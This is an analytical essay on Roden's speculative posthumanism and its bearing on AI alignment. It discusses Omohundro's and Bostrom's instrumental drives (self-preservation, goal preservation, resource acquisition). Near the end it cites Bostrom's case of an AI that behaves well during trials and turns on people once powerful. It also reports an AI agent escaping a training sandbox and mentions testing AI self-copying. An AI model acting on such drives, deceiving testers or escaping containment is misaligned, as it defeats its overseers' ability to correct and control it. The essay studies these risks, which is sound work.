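Roden got the idea of hyperplasticity from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's essay "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Omohundro argues that rational systems have "drives", including drives to protect and improve themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to win at chess can expect to win fewer games if it drops that goal, so it has a reason to keep it.

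The 2018 paper does not discuss Omohundro, but its argument implies a problem for him. To preserve its goals while improving itself, an AI has to predict which changes will leave them intact. If its goals are desires in Davidson's sense and the AI is hyperplastic, Roden's argument implies that it can't predict this. Its drive to improve itself would then conflict with its drive to preserve its goals.

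Omohundro could reply that an AI's goal might be a formula in its code, which it can copy exactly into its next version. But the formula affects what the AI does only through the rest of the system, so if the AI changes how it represents chess, the same formula might lead it to pursue something else. A better reply is that an AI that cares about its goals will avoid alterations whose effects it cannot foresee. Such an AI would use much less of its plasticity than it could, and Roden's argument would have little force against it.

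*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, a post about AI safety, argues that most properties of a mind do not last when strong goal-pursuits are at work, so a goal must actively keep itself in place to last. Omohundro gives a reason to expect an AI to try to preserve its goals, but Roden's argument gives a reason to doubt that it would always succeed.

A neural network that could edit its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would roughly approximate a hyperplastic agent. It could change any weight by a tiny amount, but many larger changes would damage it. It might have no theory of how a given edit would affect its aims. AI developers face a similar problem when they retrain a model, and they deal with it largely by testing the new version before release.

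### Bakker and the semantic apocalypse

Roden compares a hyperplastic future to the "semantic apocalypse", an idea from the Canadian novelist R. Scott Bakker. Roden describes it as the point at which science, having eliminated meaning from the rest of nature, eliminates persons as well. Bakker presented the idea in a 2008 lecture to critical theorists. According to *The Semantic Apocalypse* (Srnicek 2008), one of the replies to the lecture, he meant to provoke them out of their "self-contentment". Roden calls the rogue neuroscientist in Bakker's thriller *Neuropath*, who turns his technology on his own brain, a "beta test" hyperplastic.

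The two men were allies against Negarestani and Brassier. The blogger S. C. Hickman, writing about that dispute, compared Bakker to the prophet Jeremiah and imagined a tribunal of philosophers trying him for his "jeremiads of ignorance and blindness" (Hickman (2014), in *The Rise of the Machines*).

But Bakker and Roden start from different premises. In a 2017 essay, Bakker describes memory as a collection of automatic systems, scattered through the brain, that rely on crude shortcuts, and argues that conscious thought neglects most of what is going on. He thinks our picture of ourselves is already wrong and science will show it. This fits well with dark phenomenology. The hyperplastic argument, however, depends on the premise that beliefs are real and cannot be reduced to anything physical. Hyperplastic agents would give up talk of beliefs because it was useless to them, which Roden calls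 "instrumental" elimination, and humans could go on having beliefs. If neuroscientists matched beliefs with brain mechanisms, they would remove one of the argument's premises.

### From alien minds to unrecognisable agents

Roden has changed his mind more than once about how alien posthumans could be. In 2010 he wrote that they might be "unintelligible in human terms" and compared them to Kant's thing-in-itself, reality as it is apart from our ways of experiencing it. Two years later he denied there were grounds for calling any posthuman uninterpretable in principle. He argued that if humans could never understand some being, that inability would be part of a human essence, and he rejects such essences. He added that the technology that created posthumans might also create go-betweens, such as people who could think both in language and in some posthuman medium.

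The argument from essences is weak, because a limit on human understanding could be real and permanent without being part of an essence. The point about go-betweens is better and compatible with the hyperplastic argument. People might never understand a hyperplastic agent if they kept thinking in terms of beliefs and desires, but they might understand one if they had changed enough.

By 2016 Roden thought that posthumans could be "effectively uninterpretable" and that some possible ones were "radical aliens". A reader replied on the blog synthetic zerø that even a flower is uninterpretable in itself, since we only interpret it as it is for us. If so, being uninterpretable would not set posthumans apart from flowers. Roden's claim is more specific, since it concerns prediction. Botanists can predict a good deal about flowers, but our usual way of predicting agents might fail with posthumans.

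In the 2018 paper, Roden goes further and doubts that we could even recognise a hyperplastic agent as an agent. He presents the difficulty as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis. Scylla says that hyperplastic agents show that the concept of agency extends beyond the cases we can recognise. Charybdis finds this absurd, because a concept cannot apply where we have no way of applying it, and concludes that hyperplastic beings would not be agents. Roden thinks siding with Charybdis does not help, because we would then be saying that agents are whatever we call agents under our present practices, and those practices might not survive into the future he is concerned with.

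Scylla's position is less absurd than it sounds. The concept of a prime number applies even to primes that nobody will ever identify, because we know what it would take for a number to be prime. Functional autonomy, Roden's earlier minimal criterion for agency, could similarly let the concept of an agent apply to agents we can't identify. We might fail to notice that something was maintaining itself and still understand what it would mean for it to do so.

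Roden no longer relies on it, however. Self-maintenance seems to require something that stays the same, such as a boundary or a temperature, and he sees no reason why posthumans must have any such thing. But a hyperplastic agent does keep one thing constant, its ability to go on changing itself. Germán Sierra's *Metaplasticity* makes a similar observation about the shape-shifting alien in *The Thing*, which can become anything because its form is powerful enough to preserve itself "through the most radical changes". Something that kept rebuilding itself and surviving would be a good candidate for an agent, even if nobody knew what it wanted.

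Only agents can disconnect, so by giving up a general concept of agency, Roden loses his criteria for identifying a disconnection. He also suspects that the Wide Human is "another reification of 'us'", so it is no longer clear what posthumans would be disconnecting from. In a blog post from the same year, he treats disconnection as definable only through actual cases. This makes his position very hard to refute, but it also removes most of the thesis's content about posthumans. He could have kept functional autonomy as a fallible test and accepted that some agents might fail it.

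## Whether posthumans can be predicted and whether to create them

People may already be developing the technology that will produce posthumans, even though nobody could say in advance how to recognise one. Roden thinks this leaves us in a posthuman impasse, because both of the policies we could adopt look wrong. In the 2012 chapter he calls the first policy accounting, which means assessing the ethics of helping to create posthumans. He calls the second discounting, which means considering only how our technology will affect humans and their modestly enhanced descendants.

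Accounting looks like a duty because our own actions would have produced the posthumans, and the results could range from wonderful to the rapid extinction of everyone else. But nobody could carry out this duty if posthumans were so different from us that we couldn't tell whether their lives were worth living. Discounting is easy, but Roden considers it irresponsible.

Roden's example comes from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. A system called Economics 2.0 matches supply with demand too fast for anyone slowed by a continuous personal consciousness. Software agents trade with one another, a "journal file of bid/request transactions" replaces the first-person point of view, and the system pulverises inhabited planets to use their matter more productively. Enhanced people fare no better than ordinary ones. Stross presents this outcome as dreadful, but people facing real posthumans would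 have no author's judgement to rely on. Roden does not think we can assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than one of humans without posthumans.

Roden also gives a more specific reason why our ethics might not apply to posthumans. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that humans experience themselves as subjects partly because their senses and muscles belong to a single body. A swarm of mobile processors might have experiences without experiencing itself as a subject. Liberals such as Rawls value the ability to form and pursue a conception of a good life, and a swarm with no sense of having a life could not do that. Liberals would therefore find it hard to say what would harm it.

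In Economics 2.0, though, the people on the planets would know that losing their planets was bad, even though we may be unable to judge whether the software agents' activity has any value. The impasse is therefore more severe for judging the worth of posthuman lives than for judging what posthumans might do to us.

### Why the first disconnection would be hard to foresee

Roden supports the impasse with the claim that any disconnection would probably be diachronically emergent, a term he takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A property is diachronically emergent if it appears in the course of a process and nobody can infer it from the starting state without running the process. A standard illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and people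 learned this by running it.

A disconnection would have no precedent. Its possible causes vary widely, from mind uploading to techniques that nobody has thought of, and we don't know which would work. Roden notes that controlled nuclear fusion may break no laws of physics, but only a working prototype would prove it feasible. Similarly, we might have to build a technology to learn that it could cause a disconnection, and by then the process might have started. He concludes that the morally important features of disconnections "will not be predictable prior to their occurrence". This applies only to the first disconnection of each kind because, as Humphreys points out, once people have seen a process produce an emergent property, they can expect similar processes to produce it again.

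The conclusion is stronger than the premises. Someone could be unable to say which technologies would cause a disconnection but still be able to work out what a given technology would do. In 1940, five years before the first atomic explosion, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls described how a uranium bomb could work and warned that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. Their estimate of how much uranium it needed was far too low, but they were right about the deaths, which were what mattered morally.

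Roden's historical example supports his view. George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal logic in the nineteenth century, and nobody at the time could have foreseen the computer languages that grew out of it or their effect on the world. Logic had many more uses than the bomb. A technology capable of producing posthumans would probably be more like logic in this respect, so its effects would be harder to foresee than the bomb's. But this does not show that nobody could foresee any of them.

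### Technology that nobody steers

In *Posthuman Life* Roden adds that nobody is in a position to steer technology as a whole. He adapts this view from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued that modern technique, which includes methods of organisation as well as machines, had become autonomous and was displacing other values. Technique is "self-augmenting" because each technique makes others easier to develop, often in unrelated fields. Graphics chips designed for video games, for example, later proved very good for training neural networks.

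Ellul also thought that all technique had a single essence, efficiency. Roden rejects this in *In and Out of Control*, a paper revising Ellul's theory. He argues that a single essence conflicts with the way people copy techniques from one setting to another. He accepts that technology may augment itself and escape control, but sees no reason to think it imposes any particular values. In 2018 he wrote that planetary technology is not "even an autonomous monster ruled by impersonal principles of efficiency". If it were, we could at least predict that posthumans would be efficient, like the traders in Economics 2.0.

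People can have a good deal of control over particular technologies even if nobody controls technology as a whole. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. If nobody could influence whether posthumans appeared, there would also be little point in asking whether to create them.

### From evaluating posthumans to making them

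Roden does ask, and his answer in 2012 starts from the duty to account for posthumans:

1. We have an interest in evaluating the posthumans that our technology might produce.
2. We can evaluate them only once some exist.
3. We therefore have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman.

The third step includes becoming posthuman because ordinary humans might fail to understand posthumans, while people who had undergone similar changes might succeed.

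Roden went further in the 2011 abstract. He preferred becoming posthuman to watching others do so, since those who changed might be able to shape posthuman life. He argued that not committing to engineering posthumans would mean rejecting their value without knowing what it was. Only precaution could justify that, he wrote, and precaution requires knowing the worst case, which we cannot. He concluded that speculative posthumanism implied an "affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration".

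The published chapter drops this phrase. It acknowledges that there may be reasons against creating posthumans and concludes only that trying to create them, or to become one, is compatible with a reasonable degree of precaution. Roden was right to weaken his claim. We can know that some outcomes would be bad enough to justify not creating posthumans without knowing the worst one, and the chapter mentions the extinction of all humans. Similarly, it is usually sensible to refuse an unlabelled pill without knowing whether it would be good for us.

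Becoming posthuman might not give Roden the evaluation he wants, either. A person who had changed enough to understand posthuman life from the inside might judge it by new values and approve of the change for that reason. Roden recognised a version of this problem in 2018, when he wrote that "we cannot deliberate on becoming posthuman without pre-empting our deliberation". He thinks a government could not decide for its citizens, because a disconnection would change who was entitled to a say.

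### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle places the burden of proof on people who propose an activity that might do great public harm. In its strict form, it requires anyone who seeks a disconnection to show that it will not go very wrong. If disconnections are emergent, nobody can show this beforehand. Roden replies that the strict principle would forbid nearly every choice about technology, because the long-range effects of such choices are uncertain. It would even forbid giving a technology up, since people depend on technical systems and might suffer just as much without them.

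In its moderate form, the principle requires reasonable evidence of harm before anyone takes precautions. People would flag technologies that seemed likely to produce a bad disconnection. Roden answers that the evidence will not be available until technical change is already "poised for disconnection". Even cautious people must therefore put themselves in a position to identify the danger.

This is a good argument for approaching a disconnection but gives no reason to go through with one. People can still stop if a technology is only poised to produce posthumans, though how much that helps depends on how long they have. A rapidly self-improving AI might leave very little time, whereas Roden thinks other disconnections could take many lifetimes. Cautious people may also be able to act before they have evidence about a particular technology, if they have evidence that a whole class of agents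 would be dangerous.

Timing is also a problem. Roden says we should evaluate posthumans to achieve good outcomes or at least avoid bad ones, but evaluating them after an irreversible outcome can do neither. To take an invented example that is not Roden's, suppose posthumans are equally likely to turn out well (worth 100) or badly (worth −300), and a world without them is worth 0.

| Policy | If they turn out well | If they turn out badly | Average |
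|---|---|---|---|
| Create none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Create them irreversibly | 100 | −300 | −100 |
| Create them, and undo it at a cost of 20 if it goes badly | 100 | −20 | 40 |
| Hold a trial at a hundredth of the scale, then decide | 101 | −3 | 49 |

If people create posthumans irreversibly, they find out how the posthumans turned out but cannot act on what they learn, so the average stays at −100. The same discovery is valuable if they can undo the creation or hold a small trial first. Better odds could make irreversible creation worthwhile, but the knowledge gained afterwards would still add nothing.

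Roden could object that nobody can assign numbers like these to posthuman lives, but the point about timing does not depend on those numbers. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that in formal models, information has no value for people if it will never affect their decisions. He adds that such models assume nobody values knowledge for its own sake. Someone who did might want to meet posthumans whatever happened next, but few people would risk extinction out of curiosity. Knowledge of the first posthumans could also help with decisions about later ones, if people survived to make them.

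### Simulations and small trials

The trial in the table does so well because of two generous assumptions: that people can contain it and that it resembles what it is meant to test.

Roden argued in 2011 that simulation does not solve the problem of containment, because simulations powerful enough to predict a disconnection might themselves set off a singularity. He may be right, because although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a simulated Game of Life is a Game of Life, and a detailed simulation of an AI might likewise be an AI. Cruder simulations would be safer and could still be informative. For instance, economists could simulate a market of simple trading programs to see whether it drove out slower human traders, but they would not learn whether a much more intelligent trader had a life worth living.

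Small trials in the real world fit Roden's theory better, since he allows that a disconnection could remain partial. A few people might think in MacLennan's shared workspace for an hour a day and then tell everyone else what they could about it. But an hour a day may not reveal any important changes that emerge only after years of use. AI developers have a similar difficulty. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

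Bostrom describes a worse case, in which the AI has a reason to behave well during the trial. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, and destroy them as soon as it expects that doing so would yield more. Its behavior while weak would therefore be little evidence of what it would do once powerful.

### What Bostrom thinks we can predict

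Bostrom's paper is about superintelligent AI, and it suggests that people can know more in advance than Roden allows. Roden's 2012 chapter does not discuss it, so the comparison here is not his. Bostrom agrees that artificial minds could be very alien. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He nevertheless identifies three grounds for prediction:

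- **Design.** If the builders can make an AI stably pursue a certain goal, it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If the builders copy a human brain, the resulting AI may keep some of that person's motives.
- **Instrumental reasons.** Whatever its final goals, an intelligent agent will probably find it useful to survive, keep those goals, improve its abilities and technology, and gather resources.

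Roden's arguments weaken prediction from design the most. Bostrom assumes that the builders succeed, but a hyperplastic agent might be unable to preserve a goal while altering itself. Posthumans might also have no designer, if they arose from combining techniques that different people had developed for other purposes. Prediction from inheritance is only slightly more reliable. Bostrom himself warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt a person's values, and posthumans, by Roden's definition, have a history of technical alteration.

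Instrumental reasons, which resemble Omohundro's AI drives, are a much better basis for prediction. They do not depend on who built the agent, and Bostrom allows that an AI could pursue a goal without clear counterparts to beliefs and desires. An agent with no lasting goals would be an exception. But if posthumans have the functional autonomy that *Posthuman Life* requires of agents, we can already predict that they will need resources and have some ability to get them. Roden can avoid this prediction only by relying on his later doubts about whether agents must maintain themselves.

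Bostrom does not claim to predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, since it might obtain resources by methods nobody had thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. He and Roden can therefore agree that the details are unpredictable but disagree about whether people can foresee anything morally important without knowing them. Bostrom has the better case on human safety, because a powerful agent that wants unlimited resources and does not care about people is dangerous to them, however strange its thoughts are. Economics 2.0 is roughly what we would expect from his argument. But we cannot infer from his argument whether such an agent's existence would be good in itself, so that part of the impasse remains.

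### What this implies for alignment

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and developers try to settle as many of those aims as they can before releasing a system. In 2018 Roden wrote that posthumans could "acquire purposes not set by humans", and that technical alteration would explain this independence. For an AI, acquiring such purposes would come close to a definition of failed alignment. If alignment succeeded, an AI might become extremely intelligent without ever becoming posthuman in Roden's sense.

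If Roden is right about prediction, developers cannot be sure that the values they instil will persist in a system unlike any they have tested. They have reason to keep monitoring it and to keep the ability to correct it, however well it did in tests. But his argument does not show that alignment is hopeless. It concerns disconnections from any cause, while developers need to predict only the systems they choose to build, and they can favour those they understand.

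In *Posthuman Life*, Roden also suggests that a disconnection that looks morally dangerous to humans could be a chance to discover valuable kinds of life that we know nothing about. His position implies that successful alignment might prevent such lives from ever existing if it tied every AI to present human values. This is a reasonable worry, but a society can usually reverse excessive caution later, unlike extinction.

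### Staged limits on superintelligence

A proposal unconnected with Roden resembles the small trial in the table. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly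 beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Staged limits are a partial answer to Roden's objection that evidence comes too late, because they give people repeated opportunities to collect evidence and stop development. Like strict precaution, they put the burden of proof on the developer, but only for the next step, so nobody has to predict the whole future of AI.

Altman and Brockman suggest basing the limits on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure a few days earlier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by the chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, points out that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning. This later stage of training teaches a model, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems.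 A company could therefore make a model much more capable without bringing it any closer to a limit on perplexity.

Roden's definition of disconnection suggests that an AI could become better at acting outside human systems without becoming any better at predicting text. To detect that, companies would need to test, for instance, whether an AI could copy itself to other computers and keep running there.

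The proposal also bears on whether anyone can control technology. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, and did so "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop for a while, but losing ground to competitors gives it a reason not to stop again unless they do too. Pachocki has also written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

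Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, but they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies observed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short comment with the same title as the proposal, calls it a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the idea of proceeding in stages, but the stages will do little good unless someone can halt a company between them.
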